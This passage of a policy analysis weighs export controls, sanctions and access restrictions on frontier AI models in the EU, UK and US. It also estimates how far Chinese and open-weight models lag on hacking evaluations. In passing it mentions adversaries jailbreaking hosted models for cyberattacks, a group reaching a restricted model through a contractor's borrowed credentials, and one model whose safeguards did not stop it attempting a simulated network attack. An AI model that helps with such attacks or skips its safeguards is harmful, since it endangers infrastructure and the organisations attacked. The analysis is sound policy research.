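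A hosted model's answers are a harder case. The common list already includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. If a model hosted in Paris explained to a customer in Serbia how to write such software, the answer might need a licence even though the model did not. This argument is similar to Alan Rozenshtein's theory about American law and has the same limit.

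Article 4 lets a national authority require a licence for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. But the military part of this control applies only to countries under an arms embargo, and it covers only three uses: putting an item into a weapon or other military equipment, using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in an arms factory. It would cover a model installed in a drone, but probably not one that Russian intelligence used to break into a foreign ministry's email. That is a serious gap, given the danger that prompted the June order.

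Under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, a member state can add its own export controls to protect public security or human rights. The Netherlands used national controls in 2023 to require licences for advanced chip-making machines. France could do the same for model weights, and Article 10 allows other members to apply its list in some cases. A French control would have little to cover at present, because the current flagship model from France's Mistral is open-weight. National Law Review describes Mistral as the only developer outside America and China consistently called near-frontier. The EU's common list excludes software and technology in the public domain, so a new national entry would probably need to address publication explicitly.

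Sanctions work better than export controls for the European Union when a known adversary is using a hosted service. The Union restricted AI services to Russia in October 2025, so officials do not have to treat a model's answer as an export. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but that protects Europeans and would not stop the provider from serving customers elsewhere.

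It is unclear whether any EU member state has used its export powers on a frontier model. Authorities send an Article 4 notice to one exporter and rarely publish it, so outsiders might not hear of one.

### The United Kingdom

British export law kept much of the European system after Brexit, including control of electronic transfers. In May 2022 the government made its military end-use control much broader. It added China to the countries covered and gained the power to require a licence for unlisted items that might be used by the military, police or security forces of an embargoed country. The control would clearly cover model weights that a British developer planned to send to a Chinese military laboratory.

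Section 8 of the UK's Export Control Act 2002 bars the government from restricting, by order, ordinary scientific communication or making information generally available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it must. The minister making the order decides whether the restriction is necessary. The rule governing a British order against publishing weights would therefore be clearer than the American one, but it would protect the developer less than the First Amendment might.

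The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister review, restrict or block the acquisition of an "asset", which includes ideas, information and techniques with economic value. The Act gives source code, algorithms and software as examples, so model weights almost certainly count. Someone can acquire control of an asset by getting a right to use it, without buying it.

In July 2022 the UK government used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. That is a good precedent for blocking a license of model weights to a foreign laboratory. If London-based Google DeepMind planned such a deal, the minister could impose an interim order while officials examined it, and later block it. The minister must publish notice of a final order and the company can challenge it in court, both of which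 are improvements on Lutnick's letter.

The Act is poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, because the government would have to argue that each customer's subscription was an acquisition of rights over the model, and Parliament plainly wrote the Act with business deals in mind. The Act is equally unhelpful after a theft. It is unclear whether the government has considered applying the Act or its export powers to a frontier model.

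### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a closed model with three trillion parameters. It sends the weights to a data centre in Ireland, where it rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It then sells a business in Turkey access to the model. The business turns out to be a front for Russian military intelligence, which has found a jailbreak and is using the model to attack power companies.

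If China adopts its draft catalogue unchanged, the company will need a licence to send the weights to Ireland. The ministry promises an automatic licence for low-risk arrangements, such as a developer's own cloud abroad, but a rented data centre might not qualify. The catalogue doesn't cover the model's answers sent from Ireland to Turkey.

Irish officials have authority over the data centre. They could tell the operator that sanctions forbid it to serve Russian intelligence, but they would first have to learn who was behind the Turkish business. The dual-use regulation would help less because it defines military use narrowly. Turkey could prosecute the people running the front company if it wanted to.

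The United States has jurisdiction over the hardware but not the model, because BIS has repealed its rule on weights trained abroad. The 2,000 chips total about 31.7 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold, so using them to serve a Chinese company requires an American licence. American officials could therefore make the model hard to run, even if no American had built or used it.

The data-centre operator could also get conflicting orders. China has a regulation against foreign jurisdiction it considers improper, and its Justice Ministry applied that regulation to a European investigation of the retailer JD.com in August 2026, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). If the operator cut off the Hangzhou company to satisfy the US government, it might face a similar complaint in China. Closing only the Turkish account would avoid most of this trouble, and either the operator or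 the developer could do it in minutes if somebody told them whose account it was.

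## Who can be kept out in practice, and at what cost

A provider can close an account in minutes once it knows whose it is, but identifying the user can take investigators months. According to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening in June but had no reliable way to switch it off only for foreigners. Any order that singles out foreigners or adversaries raises the same problem of identifying them.

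### What a provider knows about its users

Someone who opens an account usually gives the provider an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The provider also sees the connection's network address. None of this shows citizenship. A network address gives a rough location, which an ordinary privacy service can disguise. Even an accurate location doesn't help much under American export law, because a Canadian tourist in Ohio is a foreign person, while a Canadian who lives there with a green card is not.

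Access through business customers is even harder to control. A software company buys access to a model and builds it into its own product, so the provider may see only one customer when thousands of people are using the model.

Passport checks would be enough to decide whether most individuals may use a model, though a Russian passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. Collecting documents from millions of existing users would take weeks, so a provider would have to build the system before an order arrived. It would also need documents from people who use the model through another company's software and never signed up with the provider.

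The useful check on a company is who owns it. Asking will identify an honest subsidiary in Singapore whose parent is in Beijing, but a shell company set up to hide its parent will name another owner, and many countries have no public register to check the answer against. Resellers cause a similar problem because they may buy access openly and pass it on to people the provider never deals with. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but it still traced traffic from thousands of accounts to Alibaba.

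Admitting only approved customers keeps out most strangers, but an approved person can still share a login. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's credentials. A check at sign-up only identifies who opened the account, so the provider also has to watch for unusual activity on it.

Identity and ownership checks work better when customers are few and large. A data centre that rents 800 H100s to one company can ask for company records and refuse the deal if the answers are poor. The November chip rule is therefore more likely to catch a front company than a rule about chatbot subscriptions would be. Checks don't help with stolen or published weights, because people can use those without signing up.

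### Three places to draw the line

A government can exclude every foreign person from a hosted model, as Lutnick did. It can exclude only named countries and the companies they control, or it can admit only approved users. An example with invented numbers shows how these rules differ.

Suppose a model has one million users. Of these, 999,000 are harmless: 400,000 Americans, 590,000 foreigners from countries the government has not named, and 9,000 people from the named countries or companies controlled there. The other 1,000 work for an adversary: 200 sign up openly, 500 pose as customers from other foreign countries, and 300 pose as Americans. The provider's checks expose 100 of the 500 who pose as other foreign customers. An approved list would admit 19,990 harmless users, and ten of the adversary's people would get in with borrowed logins.

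| Rule | Harmless users excluded | Adversaries who still get in |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude named countries and their companies** | 9,000 | 700 |
| **Exclude all foreign persons** | 599,000 | 300 |
| **Admit only approved users** | 979,010 | 10 |

Replacing the named-country rule with a ban on all foreigners would stop another 400 adversaries and exclude another 590,000 harmless people, or 1,475 for each adversary stopped. Some of those 400 would soon return using borrowed American identities.

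The benefit of having 300 adversaries instead of 700 depends on what they want. A laboratory that copies a model by collecting its answers needs a great many answers, so losing accounts slows it down. But a spy who wants a jailbroken model to write one piece of attack software needs only one account. Against a serious jailbreak, the ban on foreigners therefore gives much less protection than an approved list, at well over half the cost.

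Approved lists suit the most dangerous versions of a model, and developers already use them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and OpenAI has a "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme for security specialists. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for such access tiers but asks who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse". The same questions apply to the list of American organisations that Commerce cleared for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce is not known to have published criteria for the list, and a British bank had no obvious way to appeal.

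A list could include foreigners. Chatham House reports attempts at the June G7 summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable AI. Such a scheme would address the complaint from allies, but not from countries outside it.

### What exclusion costs

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) estimate in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. Their conclusion probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules don't treat as foreign.

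A long ban could still drive people away, because engineers who can't open the model they were hired to improve have a good reason to look for other jobs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Qian also reports that of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. People who stayed through those years probably won't leave over an 18-day ban.

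The order also shut out people defending allied countries. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that on 22 June, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. That day, defenders in the four countries other than the United States needed an American licence to use Mythos 5 lawfully.

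Customers who lose a model overnight have to move their software to another one and test it again. Keeping a second supplier ready protects them but costs money, and American providers lose some of their business even if Commerce never sends another letter. Customers already had reason to worry because Commerce had restricted chip sales the same way. National Law Review reports that a private letter in April 2025 required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government let sales resume in July without publishing any document.

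President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the problem at a G7 summit lunch in June 2026 attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he said that both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. The companies could lose customers, since a foreign bank worried about such an order can choose a supplier Washington doesn't control.

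Governments and companies were already trying to become less dependent before the June order, which strengthened the argument for their efforts. RUSI noted in June that the European Commission had just announced a "technological sovereignty" package, including a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure. A British group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK had announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Microsoft had promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

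Some companies saw the order as a sales opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser also count Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 that month as a response to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but training a model like that takes longer than a few days.

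Countries that claim independence in AI often still rely on the United States or China. National Law Review reports that those two countries control roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Many "sovereign" models are adaptations of American or Chinese ones. For example, the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the copies that the Emirates and Singapore already hold, but both countries still depend on Alibaba for better versions.

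### How far behind the other models are

Restricting access might be worth these costs if it kept a dangerous ability from an adversary for long enough. The best available measure of that delay is the lag between the leading American models and the Chinese or open-weight models that eventually match them. Evaluators usually estimate the lag by finding the older American model that did about as well as a Chinese or open-weight model on the same tests, then counting the months between the two releases.

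CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier across several fields. In July, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on software, science, mathematics and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, and similarly at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was released only about four months earlier.

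Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking alone. It gave models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on the short tasks than on the networks, where a model has to plan a whole attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

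Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index of capability. In its data up to May 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its comparison by country showed Chinese models seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months (Epoch AI). A later Epoch estimate put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, late November).

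| Evaluator and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **CAISI, April 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| **AISI, July 2026** | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, January to May 2026** | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
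| **Epoch AI, since 2023** | Best Chinese models, general index | 7 months on average |
| **Epoch AI, autumn 2026** | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Other measures make the Chinese models look closer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one general ranking by September. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that DeepSeek's newest model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on a test called LiveBench, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But we can't tell from a 3 per cent difference in score how many months it takes to close, and only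 three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

The hacking results matter most for this subject, and K3 did much worse at hacking than at web design. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. They asked models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

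K3 was still capable enough to be worrying. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a national power grid.

Open models did better in a November test by the Israeli security company A Security. Models looked for flaws planted in web applications, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them, more than any of the American models the company tried. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists competing models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, so the test can't show that DeepSeek has caught up with Mythos. It does suggest that an adversary that only wants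 to break into ordinary websites may already have what it needs.

A low price can also make up for a weaker model. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make more than 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with steps the model occasionally gets right, but not with steps it can't do at all.

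### What an order can add to the lead

An order could delay an adversary by at most the lag, and the delay may be much shorter. The United States would have some lead even without restrictions, because its laboratories have more chips and usually reach each new ability first. An adversary who borrowed an American account would not be delayed. If the June order had stayed in force and kept every adversary away from Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, a lag of four to nine months would have meant that adversaries had a comparable open model between early October 2026 and early March 2027.

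A few months can still be very useful to defenders. AISI describes the gap as time for people with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. A power company may need months to install a repair because it can't shut down its equipment at will. AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it could not say whether open models would match these two as quickly as they had matched earlier closed models.

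This argument only works if defenders have access during those months. The order lasted 18 days, which is 8 to 15 per cent of a four-to-seven-month window. British defenders lost access for that time, while American agencies' adversaries could still look for an account to borrow or a Chinese model to download. An order that kept vetted defenders on the system would use the lead much better.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions also lengthen the lead. Tom's Hardware reports that the lead could grow to nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to copy. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese laboratories couldn't keep up without American chips. The nine-month lead is a forecast, but the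 chip shortage has already affected release dates.

The evidence on copying through distillation is more mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because the American models it allegedly learned from filter out answers about hacking. But K3's developer, Moonshot, may instead have put less work into that skill. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, doesn't treat distillation as the main reason that Chinese laboratories keep pace. Either way, slowing rival laboratories doesn't require cutting off ordinary foreign customers.

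### Whether denial sends users to China

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access is self-defeating. After three years of tighter chip controls, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and they think the controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. They add that foreign customers learned from the Fable 5 cutoff that American AI is unreliable. As evidence of a shift, they cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

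Most of that rise can't be a reaction to an order from June 2026. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes the Chinese share look too large, and companies that run open models on their own machines, which makes it look too small.

Price explains more of the shift. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report released on 20 November, found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price buyers wanted. Uren (2026), summarising the report in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Three American companies that no ban on foreigners was aimed at, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the programming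 tool Cursor), told the committee's investigators that they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

Denial probably matters more to foreign governments than to software companies, because a government has to plan for a possible falling-out with Washington. Denial also matters more for open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that restricting American open releases would send still more developers to Chinese ones. This is plausible, since a developer who can't get an American model's weights can download Qwen's the same day.

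The claim that chip controls sped up China's laboratories is harder to test, because nobody knows how fast the laboratories would have improved with all the chips they wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that after Washington allowed some H200 sales, Beijing tried to create demand for Chinese chips by discouraging its laboratories from buying H200s. That suggests American controls aren't the only cause of China's push for independence, and that lifting them wouldn't end it.

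Officials who want to protect the lead also need to decide how large it must be. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She was writing about whether America could safely slow its own AI development, but the same uncertainty could keep an emergency order in place indefinitely, since a longer lead always looks safer. It would be better to base the order's length on the time needed for repairs. If electricity companies need ten weeks to fix the flaws that a new model can find, officials have a reason to restrict that model for ten weeks, provided the companies can use it in the meantime.
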